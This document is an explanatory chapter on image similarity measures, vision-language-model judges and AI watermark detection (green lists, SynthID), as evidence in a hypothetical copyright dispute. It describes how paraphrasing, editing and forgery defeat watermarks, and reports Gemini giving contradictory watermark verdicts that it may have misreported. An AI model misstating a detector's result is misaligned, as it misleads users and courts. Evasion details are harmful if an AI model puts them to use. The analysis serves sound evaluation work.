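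Structural similarity (SSIM) and Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) are common image measures that don't reduce each picture to one embedding. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows across the two pictures, without a trained model. LPIPS passes both pictures through an image-recognition network and adds up the differences in the network's internal responses. LPIPS is a distance, so a lower number means the pictures are more alike, but some researchers reverse the scale. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026), for example, uses 1 − LPIPS. A report should state whether a higher or lower score means more alike.

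The other three measures compare embeddings. CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions, SSCD was trained to recognise edited copies of a picture, and DreamSim was tuned to predict which pictures people find alike.

| Measure | Responds mainly to | How it could mislead in Marlow's case |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Local structure and brightness | A slight tilt of the poster lowers the score |
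| LPIPS | Texture and colour | Loose washes in a similar palette raise the score |
| CLIP | Subject matter | Any heron in a flooded building scores high |
| SSCD | Whether one picture is an edited copy of the other | A redrawn heron in a new pose may score low |
| DreamSim | Likeness as people judge it, including layout and foreground objects | Protected and unprotected features both raise the score |

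*A Novel Image Similarity Metric for Scene Composition Structure* (2025) reports that turning a picture by 90 degrees hardly changes its CLIP similarity to the original. SSIM and LPIPS, by contrast, penalise noise and blur even when the arrangement of the scene stays the same.

The measures can also disagree about which picture is the likely source. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Chen, Vice and colleagues, 2026) uses several measures to compare one generated image with the same five candidate training pictures. The table leaves out the second and third candidates because no measure put either one closest.

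| Measure | First candidate | Fourth candidate | Fifth candidate | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.349 | 0.342 | 0.355 | Fourth |
| SSIM | 0.486 | 0.611 | 0.631 | Fifth |
| SSCD | 0.386 | 0.247 | 0.239 | First |
| DreamSim | 0.755 | 0.681 | 0.697 | First |

By SSIM, the first candidate was the least similar of the five. By LPIPS, it ranked behind the fourth by only 0.007, a gap too small to mean much. This single example shows how an expert who tried every measure and reported only one could name almost any source. The researchers chose it to promote their own measure, though, so it doesn't show how often measures disagree. Marlow's expert should choose the measure before seeing the scores, for a reason connected to the claim, and disclose any others she tried.

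### The legal test that the score has to inform

The Ninth Circuit's two-stage test goes back to a 1977 case, *Sid & Marty Krofft Television v. McDonald's*, in which the makers of a children's television programme sued over the characters in McDonald's advertisements. A plaintiff must pass both the extrinsic and the intrinsic test. An expert's measurement could matter most at the extrinsic stage, where a judge who finds too little similarity in protected elements can end the case before it reaches a jury.

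The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, set out a more explicit method in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a dispute over software. It has three steps, here applied to Marlow's heron:

1. **Abstraction.** Describe the work at several levels, from the general to the particular. Marlow's page shows a bird in clothes, then a heron in a yellow raincoat in a flooded library, then this heron with its particular buttons, its broken umbrella and its pose.
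2. **Filtration.** Remove what copyright doesn't protect, such as the idea of a heron in a raincoat, the loose washes as a style, the long legs and bill that every heron has, and the reflections that any flooded room would show.
3. **Comparison.** Compare only what remains with the poster.

The expert can't filter out unprotected elements one by one, because a court may protect an original selection and arrangement of them. According to *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (2024), courts also require more similarity when the copied work is less original. In *Apple v. Microsoft* (1994), Apple lost because the Windows interface was similar but not "virtually identical" to Apple's unoriginal interface elements. No single threshold on a similarity score could therefore match the law, even if the score measured the right kind of similarity.

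### Why a whole-image score does no filtering

An embedding model processes the entire picture. If the poster and Marlow's page have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the herons, the water, the palette and the umbrella have all contributed, and the number can't be divided into protected and unprotected parts. CLIP is an awkward choice because it responds mainly to subject matter, which is usually the part of a picture that anyone may reuse.

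*RLCP* (2024), a method for steering image generators away from copying, combines CLIP and LPIPS into a single score meant to mimic the courts' tests. But CLIP scores subject matter and LPIPS scores texture and colour, so the combined score counts similarity in both idea and style without filtering out either.

A whole-image score can also be too low. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, note that averaging over the whole picture dilutes a copied logo or other small detail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the umbrella fills 5 per cent of the poster and matches Marlow's perfectly, while the rest has a similarity of 0.30. The average is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.335, hardly different from the score of a picture with no umbrella. Yin and colleagues instead compare regions, which they find using the generator's attention maps. These maps record which parts of a picture the model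 linked to which words of the prompt. A company could use this method on its own generator, but Marlow's expert doesn't have the prompt or, perhaps, the generator. The maps also pick out regions by the words of the prompt, and these may not be the parts that copyright protects.

More simply, the expert can cut the heron out of both pictures and compare only the cut-outs, after agreeing with Marlow's lawyer which elements are in dispute. Choosing those elements is partly a legal judgment, and she should say so in her report. She also has to cut the heron out of every picture in the reference population.

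On the extrinsic test, Marlow's expert can describe specific shared elements, measure them, and say how often they appear in independent work. She can also help with filtration by using CLIP to search for older pictures of birds in raincoats. If she finds hundreds, the shop has a good argument that the raincoat is a stock element. DreamSim comes closest to predicting an ordinary viewer's impression, but that impression belongs to the intrinsic test, which experts may not address.

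### Thresholds borrowed from another job

*Safer Prompts* (Reißinger, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a CLIP similarity above 0.85 as a "high IP infringement risk". The threshold comes from earlier research that used it to find near-duplicate pictures in training data, where a false match does little harm because the developer loses only one picture among billions. The threshold came with no measurement of how often pictures made independently by different artists exceed it.

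The researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 the captions of 5,000 training pictures and kept the 67 captions whose results had a similarity score above 0.85 with at least one picture in a collection of about 12 million. They then generated 75 new pictures for each of those captions. Of these 5,025 pictures, 2,082 (41 per cent) scored above 0.85. Longer prompts that asked for originality in several steps cut the number to 484.

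These figures are useful for comparing prompts, because the same threshold applied throughout. They don't show that 41 per cent of the pictures, or any other share, would infringe. One example prompt asks for Van Gogh's café terrace at night, which is no longer in copyright. The search also took the closest of some 12 million pictures, which gives each output that many chances of a high score. Marlow's expert compares the poster with one page, so even a well-tested threshold from that search would be wrong for that comparison.

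A threshold chosen by experiment can still mislead if the experiment's labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues chose 0.938 because it gave the highest accuracy on 1,200 image pairs they had collected. But most of the pairs they counted as copies were "style" copies, which share a look but differ in their objects or shapes, and copyright usually permits that kind of imitation. The threshold was also fragile. When they altered one copied image in ten ways, such as adding noise, flipping it and covering part of it, the score fell below 0.938 in seven cases, although they describe the match as preserved.

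### Calibrating against independent works

A better threshold is based on how similar pictures are when nobody has copied. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* set one this way for paintings. It took 2,500 human artworks in ten styles and used the same measure to find the most similar work to each within its style. The threshold was the 99th percentile of those scores, which only 1 per cent of the human works exceeded. The study then searched the human works for the closest match to each of 2,500 pictures from Stable Diffusion and 2,500 from an older model, Latent Diffusion.

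About 25 pictures per model would have exceeded each threshold by chance if the generated pictures resembled human works only as much as human works resemble one another. CLIP flagged none from either model. SSIM and LPIPS flagged none from Stable Diffusion, but SSIM flagged one from Latent Diffusion and LPIPS flagged six.

All seven flags were false. LPIPS matched five pictures, mostly single portraits, to a crowded religious scene by Correggio, apparently because of their warm colours and soft texture. It matched another, an ornate religious scene, to Van Dyck's portrait of a man in armour. SSIM paired a dark painting by Edwin Dickinson with a brightly coloured picture that had similar brushwork, at 0.657 against a threshold of 0.643. The researchers found these errors by looking at the pictures. This check takes a few minutes, and no expert should skip it.

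The absence of CLIP flags is weaker evidence against copying than it seems. If each picture had a 1 per cent chance of being flagged, 2,500 pictures would produce no flags about once in 80 billion tries. The generated pictures must therefore have differed from the human works in some systematic way, so a threshold set on human works was too strict for them. A generated copy might score below that threshold, and the study reports no test on known copies that would show whether this happens. It also searched only 2,500 artworks, a tiny sample of what the models had trained on.

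The method still suits Marlow's case better than any borrowed threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the poster scores 0.88 against her page on CLIP, which is a high risk under the 0.85 rule. Her expert scores the page against the 5,000 unrelated heron pictures and finds that 700 of them exceed 0.85, because they also show herons in water. The 99th percentile is 0.93, so the poster's score is unremarkable. If the cut-out herons score higher than all but 5 of the 5,000, that would be worth telling the judge, and the expert could express it as a likelihood ratio.

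*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* also offers a test for whole groups of pictures. It embeds two groups, measures how far apart they are, and shuffles the pictures between the groups 500 times to see how often chance produces as large a gap. Six to ten pictures from each side were usually enough to tell human paintings from generated ones. The study concludes that the models mostly produce new combinations rather than just repeating their training data. A company might cite that against Marlow, but the study warns that a generator that copies only rarely would still pass. The size of the gap depends on the embedding. Human paintings and Stable Diffusion's pictures were 0.235 apart on CLIP, 0.145 on DreamSim and 0.047 in Stable Diffusion's own internal representation.

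### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, can attempt the filtering that a similarity score leaves out. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to follow the steps of *Altai*. The system first prompts the model to break both pictures into elements such as composition and colour, then prompts it to identify the elements that copyright probably doesn't protect. Three copies of the model score the similarity of the remaining elements from 0 to 1, then read one another's reasons and revise their scores for up to five rounds. Another copy gives the final score.

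The researchers tested it on three sets of image pairs and tuned each method's threshold for the best balance between missed copies and false flags. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method classified correctly.

| Method | 4,000 pairs rated for likeness | Cartoon characters | Famous artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 26.9 | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| SSCD | 43.7 | 58.3 | 90.0 |
| RLCP | 27.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
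| PDF-Emb, trained on pairs like those in the first set | 79.9 | 61.7 | 81.7 |
| CopyJudge | 75.7 | 91.7 | 93.3 |

The cartoon result is impressive because hashes and copy detectors fail on redrawn characters. But the set has only 60 pictures, and the researchers picked the clear cases themselves. They labelled half of the pictures as infringing, so a program that flagged everything would also get RLCP's 50 per cent.

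CopyJudge's result is less impressive on the first set, which is larger. The scores imply that about 27 per cent of the pairs in this set counted as infringing, so a program that always answered "not infringing" would be right about 73 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than CopyJudge. Yin and colleagues' region method got 73.5 per cent on nearly the same test. Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge these methods, though, because a program that always says no would never find a copy.

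The labels also limit what these results can show. People rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as infringement. The raters were not asked to ignore ideas, styles or stock elements, so a system that filtered out these elements perfectly would lose marks whenever two pictures shared an unprotected style. Adding the abstraction and filtration steps to a single model raised accuracy from 73.7 to 76.5 per cent on 200 pairs, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

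*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 generated pictures involving Batman, Iron Man, Spider-Man, Superman and Super Mario. Some showed the character, and others were deliberate near misses, such as a masked vigilante generated with an instruction to avoid Batman. The models flagged between 70 and 100 per cent of the pictures labelled as infringing, but only 37 to 82 per cent of their flags were correct, depending on the test. GPT-4o, given labelled examples, flagged every infringing Batman picture, but 61 per cent of its Batman flags were still wrong.

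For the 50 hardest pictures, ten people judged whether the character resembled the original, and the majority decided the label. Their judgment is closer to the jury's question in the intrinsic test than to anything an expert may address, and it still leaves out access and protected expression. The researchers acknowledge that their labels don't correspond to legal thresholds.

Tests closer to real disputes also have gaps. *Semantic to Structure* (2025) includes 30 pairs from real infringement allegations, but chose them by human ratings rather than court decisions. *From Imitation to Innovation* (2025) tried its tool on 19 infringing images from legal cases. Five legal professionals rated the tool 4.5 out of 5 for its interface, clear language, detail and recommendations, but those ratings don't measure whether its answers were correct. The test also couldn't produce a false positive rate,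 because it included no innocent images. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which covers writing under EU law, found its judge reliable for very high or very low similarity but less so for borderline pairs, the kind most likely to reach trial. The researchers made the test pairs themselves and say the results don't establish agreement with lawyers or courts.

### What automated judges are good for

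These tools are best used to screen large numbers of pictures before anyone has made an accusation. A company that generates a million pictures a day can't have lawyers look at each one. A model that catches nearly every recognisable character greatly reduces the number that need review, even if half its flags are wrong, and a person can reject the false ones. Rights holders searching online shops can screen pictures the same way.

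A model can also help an expert prepare by listing the elements two pictures share. It may notice that both herons hold the umbrella under the left wing, which anyone can check by looking. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Legal scholars have long complained that substantial similarity is vague, and a method that the other side can rerun on thousands of pictures has an advantage over one witness's opinion. The models in these tests are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have improved quickly at related tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports one example.

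Even with better models, the explanation for a verdict may tell a court little about how the model reached it. In the portrait study, the cues that models cited matched their verdicts rather than the truth about the picture, and their stated confidence was mostly uninformative. In the superhero benchmark, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for a "plausible reason" why each picture was a violation, which invites a justification whether or not one exists.

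Agreement among several models isn't independent confirmation either. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and models to compare pairs of pictures by how strongly each expressed certain values, rather than by similarity. The models agreed with one another 74 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people. But the best model agreed only modestly with the human majority, and the others barely did. People called half of the 60 pairs about the same, while the majority of models did so for only 5. CopyJudge's three debaters are copies of one model, so they are likely to share such habits.

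These systems could be tested on image pairs from decided court cases, but there are few such pairs because most disputes settle, and verdicts don't always depend on how similar the images are. In the Miles Davis tattoo case, a copy detector that flagged the tattoo would be correct that it was traced from the photograph, but a system trained to predict verdicts would have to label the two images dissimilar, as the jury did.

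## How a watermark detector reaches its result

The measures so far compare two items, but a watermark detector looks for a hidden signal in the suspect item alone. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in text, so suppose first that a website sells an unauthorised sequel to Marlow's novel and she thinks a chatbot wrote it.

### Counting green tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a text watermark that works by tilting the model's choice of words. For each new token, the software does the following:

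1. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, usually 50,000 or more.
2. A hash function turns the previous token into a number, which starts a random number generator.
3. The generator puts a fixed share of the vocabulary, g, on a "green list" and the rest on a red list. A different previous token produces different lists.
4. The software adds a constant to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks the next token at random as usual.

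Adding a constant of 2 to the logits of green tokens multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by about 7.4. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and every token is equally probable, the chance of choosing a green token rises from 25 to 71 per cent. If the model gives one red token a 99 per cent chance, that token still has about a 97 per cent chance after the boost. The watermark therefore changes the text mainly where several tokens have similar probabilities.

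The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will land on green about as often as chance predicts, and the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − gT) ÷ √(T × g × (1 − g))

G is the number of green tokens in the text, T is the total number of tokens, and g is the share expected to be green by chance. The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the expected count, gT. The usual threshold is 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000.

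Suppose g is 0.25 and a 200-token passage of the sequel contains 80 green tokens. An unmarked passage of that length would contain 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so z is 30 ÷ 6.1, or about 4.9, and the detector reports a watermark. A 50-token passage with 20 green tokens has the same 40 per cent share, but its expected count is 12.5, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so z is only about 2.4 and the detector does not report a watermark. Roughly one unmarked 50-token passage in 70 would have at least 20 green tokens by chance. At a 40 per cent share, a text needs 134 tokens, about 100 words, before z passes 4.

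The false positive rate calculated from z is approximate because it relies on the normal distribution. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the test's measured false positive rate was consistently higher than the theoretical one. For 80 green tokens in 200, the normal distribution gives a false positive rate of about one in two million, while an exact calculation gives one in 450,000. An expert should present the exact figure, which is still very strong evidence.

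Repetition is a more serious problem. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name forty times scores forty green tokens from one chance assignment. A novel repeats its characters' names on nearly every page, so the detector could flag one written by a human. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once, and Marlow's expert should check that the detector does so.

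### Predictable text

In tests on a small model with g at 0.25 and a constant of 2, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 99.4 per cent of about 500 marked passages of 200 tokens. With a constant of 1, they detected 73 per cent. They found no false positives, but 500 texts are too few to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000, because the true rate could have been as high as 0.6 per cent.

Most of the misses were predictable passages, because the watermark can influence the next word only when the model has more than one likely option. One was a sports report full of dates and times in a fixed format, with a z of 2.4. Another was an interview with an Australian footballer that the model had memorised and reproduced word for word, with a z of −1.1.

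This matters in copyright cases. If the sequel's website had posted whole chapters of Marlow's novel that a chatbot wrote out from memory, an overlap measure would easily find the copying, but the watermark would probably be missing or faint. The website couldn't use a missing watermark to show that no AI was involved.

### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

SynthID is a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the text version, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. It picks each token by a knockout tournament and has no green list. The paper's example has eight entrants and three rounds.

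The software draws eight candidates for the next token using the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. A secret key and the last four tokens determine three scores for each token, each either 0 or 1. In the first round, the software pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher first score from each pair, breaking ties at random. It then pairs the remaining four by their second scores and the last two by their third, and the winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments.

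The detector recomputes the scores of the words in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text should score higher. If a first-round pair contains two different words, the winner has a score of 1 three times in four, instead of half the time. If both candidates are the same word, the round adds no evidence. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia* where the next word has to be "Mathematica". All the candidates would be the same, so nothing would mark the choice.

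Unlike a green list, a tournament with two candidates in each match leaves every word's probability unchanged when averaged over random keys. Google compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

### The learned mark in SynthID-Image

The image version works differently because a picture has no sequence of word choices to tilt. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder scores any picture for whether the mark is there. Training rewards the pair when the decoder separates marked from unmarked pictures, including ones that have been cropped, compressed or otherwise altered, and it limits how visible the encoder's changes may be. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it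 with any generator.

The decoder has no formula like the one for z, so Gowal and colleagues set its threshold after training. They run it on pictures whose status they know and choose the threshold that gives the false positive rate they want. They avoid calculated rates because the bits in such marks, like those in perceptual hashes, don't behave like fair coin flips. They compare systems at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, but that is a research setting. An expert would need the rate for the threshold in the detector she used.

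The mark can also contain a short message, for instance to distinguish one company's pictures from another's. The version Google offers to partners has room for 136 bits.

Some pictures are hard to watermark invisibly, including sparse drawings, abstract paintings, pictures with gradual changes of colour and perhaps pale watercolours.

### Uncertain results

A detector that must answer yes or no makes most of its mistakes on scores near the threshold. Google's researchers therefore let the detector decline to answer. For images, Gowal and colleagues count how many known unmarked pictures score at least as high as the one being tested, and how many known marked pictures score at least as low.

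Suppose, with invented figures, that the company keeps 9,999 unmarked pictures and 9,999 marked ones. A photograph of the poster gets a score that 299 of the unmarked pictures equal or exceed, so its p-value as an unmarked picture is (299 + 1) ÷ (9,999 + 1), or 3 per cent. Of the marked pictures, 199 score as low or lower, so its p-value as a marked picture is 2 per cent. The company reports a mark only if the first p-value is 0.1 per cent or less, and no mark only if the second is 1 per cent or less. The photograph meets neither standard, so the result is "uncertain", which Marlow can't present as a weak positive.

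Uncertain results can also make a detection rate look better than it is. If a detector returns "uncertain" for 40 of 100 marked texts and finds the mark in 57 of the other 60, the company can truthfully report 95 per cent detection among the texts for which the detector gave a definite result, even though it found the mark in only 57 of the 100.

### Who holds the detector and the key

If a company publishes its key, anyone can check a text but also work out which words to avoid. Most companies therefore keep the key or image decoder private and let outsiders submit files. Kohli (2026) announced on 7 October 2026, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, that Google was opening its standalone detector to the public. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) lists the companies whose marks the detector reads. The other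 entries in the table come from Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the page for OpenAI's public checker, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

| Detector | Who can use it | Marks it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector website | Anyone | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, in images, video and audio |
| Gemini app | Signed-in users | Google only, in images, video and audio |
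| OpenAI's checker | Anyone | OpenAI only, in images, audio and PDFs |
| Claude's text detector | Approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers | Claude only, in text |

Claude's mark is a version of SynthID-Text, but Anthropic uses its own key, so Google's text detector would not find it.

Marlow's expert can't measure how often a detector is wrong through public access alone. She would want to run her 5,000 unrelated heron pictures through it, but *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's website bars bulk queries. Gemini allows about ten image checks a day, so checking all the pictures would take about 500 days. OpenAI considers requests for higher limits case by case. Without higher limits, she depends on the company's own figures or on a court order.

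### What a positive result supports

A detected mark is good evidence that a system using that watermark made or edited at least part of the item. Google describes its own results in nearly the same way. Anthropic warns that its detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and a translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original.

If the expert finds OpenAI's mark in the freelancer's file, the freelancer could reply that he painted the heron himself and used ChatGPT only to tidy the background. A detector that shows where the mark is would help to test that story. Google's 2025 announcement of its trial version of such a tool, *SynthID Detector*, says it highlights the parts of an item most likely to contain a watermark. The mark doesn't identify the user, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, warns against inferring a prompt,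 an account or a creator from it.

Marlow could also cause a misleading result herself if she touched up her photograph of the poster with one of Google's AI editing tools, because the tool could add a watermark that the poster never had. Her expert should test the freelancer's original file first, and after that only unedited photographs of the poster.

### What a missing mark supports

When the detector finds no mark, the result supports almost no conclusion about where the content came from. The generator may not add marks, the model may predate the watermark, the picture may have been too simple to mark, or editing may have removed the mark. Text can also go unmarked for other reasons. For example, several older Claude models may not mark their output reliably when a developer changes the temperature from its default.

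A positive result from a watermark detector can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose, roughly, that 30 per cent of AI-made posters come from systems whose marks the detector reads, and that 80 per cent of those marks survive printing and photographing. The detector would then flag 24 per cent of AI-made posters. If it also flags 0.1 per cent of hand-painted ones, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 240, which means it multiplies the odds that AI made the poster by 240. A negative result has a ratio of 0.76, which lowers those odds by only about a quarter.

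A negative result is stronger evidence against a narrower claim. If a witness swears that a file came straight from a current version of one generator, and the detector finds the mark in 97 per cent of files fresh from that generator, a missing mark is strong evidence against the witness's claim.

Some companies describe negative results more carefully than others. OpenAI calls one an absence of detected evidence, which doesn't prove that a person made the item. Google tells users on its help page that a missing SynthID mark means its AI did not create or edit the picture, but acknowledges on the same page that heavy alteration can defeat detection. The shop's lawyer might quote Google's claim about missing marks, so Marlow's lawyer should have the acknowledgment about alteration ready.

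### SynthID in the news

OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026. According to its report *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it began by marking images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, because signed records are easily lost when people upload, resize or screenshot a file. It added audio in July and text in the European Union in October.

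In July 2026 a picture that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on X and Reddit. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, as eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* also credited Google. Google designed the watermark, but OpenAI's generator made the picture. Payne (2026) established this in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* by running the picture through OpenAI's own tool. An expert who reports "a SynthID watermark" should therefore also report whose generator embedded it.

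Payne also noted tangled tubing and a warped background, and found no news reports that supported the picture. Snopes uses SynthID in nearly all its stories about fake images but doesn't recommend relying on it alone. Within days, a real photograph of McConnell with his wife appeared, and people on X claimed that it was old or AI-generated. This showed SynthID's limits, because a missing watermark couldn't have settled either claim. McCullough (2026) reports in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release* that PolitiFact consulted several digital forensics experts, who found no evidence of AI generation.

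### Asking a chatbot for the result

Until October 2026, most people who wanted to check for Google's SynthID watermark had to ask Gemini. In January, reporters at The Intercept asked it about a picture from the White House's X account that showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. An earlier post of the same scene showed her composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes three answers from the same day. Gemini first cited SynthID and answered that Google's AI had probably made or altered the picture, and The Intercept published that answer. Asked again, Gemini called the picture an authentic photograph and didn't mention SynthID. Less than an hour later, it cited SynthID again but answered that Google's AI had not made the picture.

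Google could not reproduce the first answer and asked for the exact prompt, which the reporters had not saved. It never explained the discrepancy. The White House didn't dispute that the picture was doctored, but nobody outside Google can tell whether the detector first found a watermark that wasn't there or later missed a real one. The detector may also have been right every time, and Gemini may have misreported the result.

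In July, Lead Stories found a reproducible fault. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* describes four chats in which Schenk uploaded a real picture or video and an AI-generated one, in different orders. Gemini gave the second file the first file's result every time. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's own tests were consistent with that. The fault probably doesn't explain The Intercept's experience, because it would have repeated the first answer rather than reversed it.

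Gemini can make errors that a detector alone would not, because its language model has to recognise that a question calls for a check, send the detector the right file, match the result to that file and put it into words. When Google launched the feature, Kohli and Richardson (2025) wrote in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini would check for the watermark and also "use its own reasoning". A user who sees only the final sentence can't separate the watermark result from that reasoning, and a judge would have the same trouble with it as the judge in *Matter of Weber* had with Copilot.

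For an image, OpenAI's API returns a record instead of a sentence. The record gives the time of the check and has separate entries for the signed record of origin and the watermark, each marked "detected" or "not_detected". A log of such records would suit certification under Rule 902(13). But the sample record in OpenAI's guide contains no score, threshold or error rate, and nothing that identifies the file. Marlow's expert would have to save the file's cryptographic hash with the record, because the shop's lawyer could otherwise question which picture she had tested.

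## How well watermarks survive editing and resist forgery

People may print a watermarked image, photograph the print and send the photo through a messaging app before anyone runs a detector on it. This ordinary handling can destroy the watermark. Someone can also remove the watermark on purpose, or forge one by putting a generator's watermark on something the generator didn't make.

A lost or removed mark helps the shop, which denies that AI made the poster. It also helps the generator's company if Marlow wants to sue it, because she can no longer tie the poster to its system. Proof that the freelancer had removed a mark would contradict his claim that he painted the picture by hand, since a hand-painted picture has no mark to remove. But when a detector finds nothing, the result doesn't show whether someone removed a mark or the photograph was bad. Forging a mark helps someone who wants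 to claim that an image is AI-made. Marlow could plant a mark on a genuine painting, and a politician could plant one on an embarrassing photograph and then call it a fake. Whenever a detector finds a mark, the shop can also suggest that it was forged, even if it wasn't.

Editing therefore mainly limits what a missing mark can prove, while forgery limits what a detected mark can prove.

### Text watermarks after editing

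Liang, Wang and colleagues built a platform called WaterPark and used it to test 10 text watermarks against 12 kinds of change (*Watermark under Fire*, 2024). They set each detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, then counted how many marked texts it still found after the changes. The table gives the percentage found for three of the watermarks. The text came from Qwen2.5 14B, an open-weight model, which summarised the findings of research papers. The fixed-list watermark in the table is a variant of Kirchenbauer's green-list watermark that keeps the same green words at every position.

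| Change to the marked text | Green list | Fixed green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| All in lower case | 83.1 | 97.6 | 85.6 |
| Synonyms | 88.7 | 97.6 | 91.9 |
| Typing errors | 22.2 | 93.0 | 32.1 |
| One marked block, a quarter of a longer text | 83.3 | 71.4 | 82.9 |
| One marked block, a tenth of a longer text | 0.0 | 85.7 | 3.9 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.7 | 97.6 | 65.4 |
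| Moderate paraphrase | 48.5 | 87.7 | 49.8 |
| Translation and back | 22.2 | 92.1 | 23.2 |

SynthID-Text and the original green list fail under much the same conditions because both use the preceding tokens to decide which tokens to favour. SynthID-Text uses the last four, so changing one token disturbs that token's score and the scores of the next four. A fixed green list avoids this problem, but anyone who collects enough marked text can estimate which tokens are on it, which makes the mark easier to forge.

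Some of these figures probably rest on very few texts. The fixed list did better when a tenth of the text was marked than when a quarter was, which makes sense only as noise. The figures of 85.7 and 71.4 per cent are also six sevenths and five sevenths, so they could come from as few as seven texts. With a different model and ordinary web text, the same watermark's detector found only 13 and 19 per cent in those two tests.

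Detection also depends heavily on which model generated the text. After moderate paraphrasing of web text, the green-list detector found 85.8 per cent of marked texts from OPT, a small older model, but only 33.4 per cent from Llama 3. Llama 3 has about half OPT's perplexity, so its next word is more predictable and the watermark has less room to influence word choice. One method, which ties each token to a place in a secret random sequence, ranked first of six on OPT after this paraphrasing but fifth on Llama 3, although Liang and colleagues describe the ranking of the methods as consistent across models. If Marlow thinks a particular chatbot wrote the sequel to her novel, an error rate measured on some other model won't be of much use to the court.

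These rates would be lower at a threshold strict enough for court. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of texts makes about 300 times as many false accusations as one that uses the usual green-list threshold of 4. The paraphrasing program was also weaker than the tools people now have. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite 100 detected texts for each watermark, one round brought detection below 30 per cent for every watermark. They exclude rewriters this capable from the attacks they mainly consider, but anyone can now use one.

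Paraphrasing weakens a negative watermark result much more than it weakens a positive one. In WaterPark, a SynthID-Text detection on unedited text has a likelihood ratio of about 100 (a true positive rate of 99.8 per cent against a false positive rate of 1 per cent), and the ratio is still about 50 after moderate paraphrase. A missing mark cuts the odds that the model wrote the text by a factor of about 500 if the text is unedited, but only halves them if it has been moderately paraphrased.

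### A test against courtroom standards

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026), Tamim and Khan asked whether text watermarks could meet the Daubert factors and the four-phase forensic process in NIST's SP 800-86. They tested the original green list, the fixed list and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. For each method, they generated 30 marked texts of 50 tokens from 15 prompts. A small language model then rewrote each text up to 15 times. Tamim and Khan kept only rewrites that stayed close in meaning, changed enough of the wording and had a similar length, which left 846 across the three methods.

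| Result | Green list | Fixed green list | SynthID-Text, open-source version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited marked texts detected | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Rewrites of detected texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Rewritten human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 |
| Readiness score, out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |

The detectors missed 70 to 83 per cent of the marked texts before any editing, and 98 to 100 per cent of the rewrites of detected texts lost the mark. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 5.4 per cent of the human-written controls. Rerunning the experiments gave identical results, so random variation in the detectors' output didn't cause the failures.

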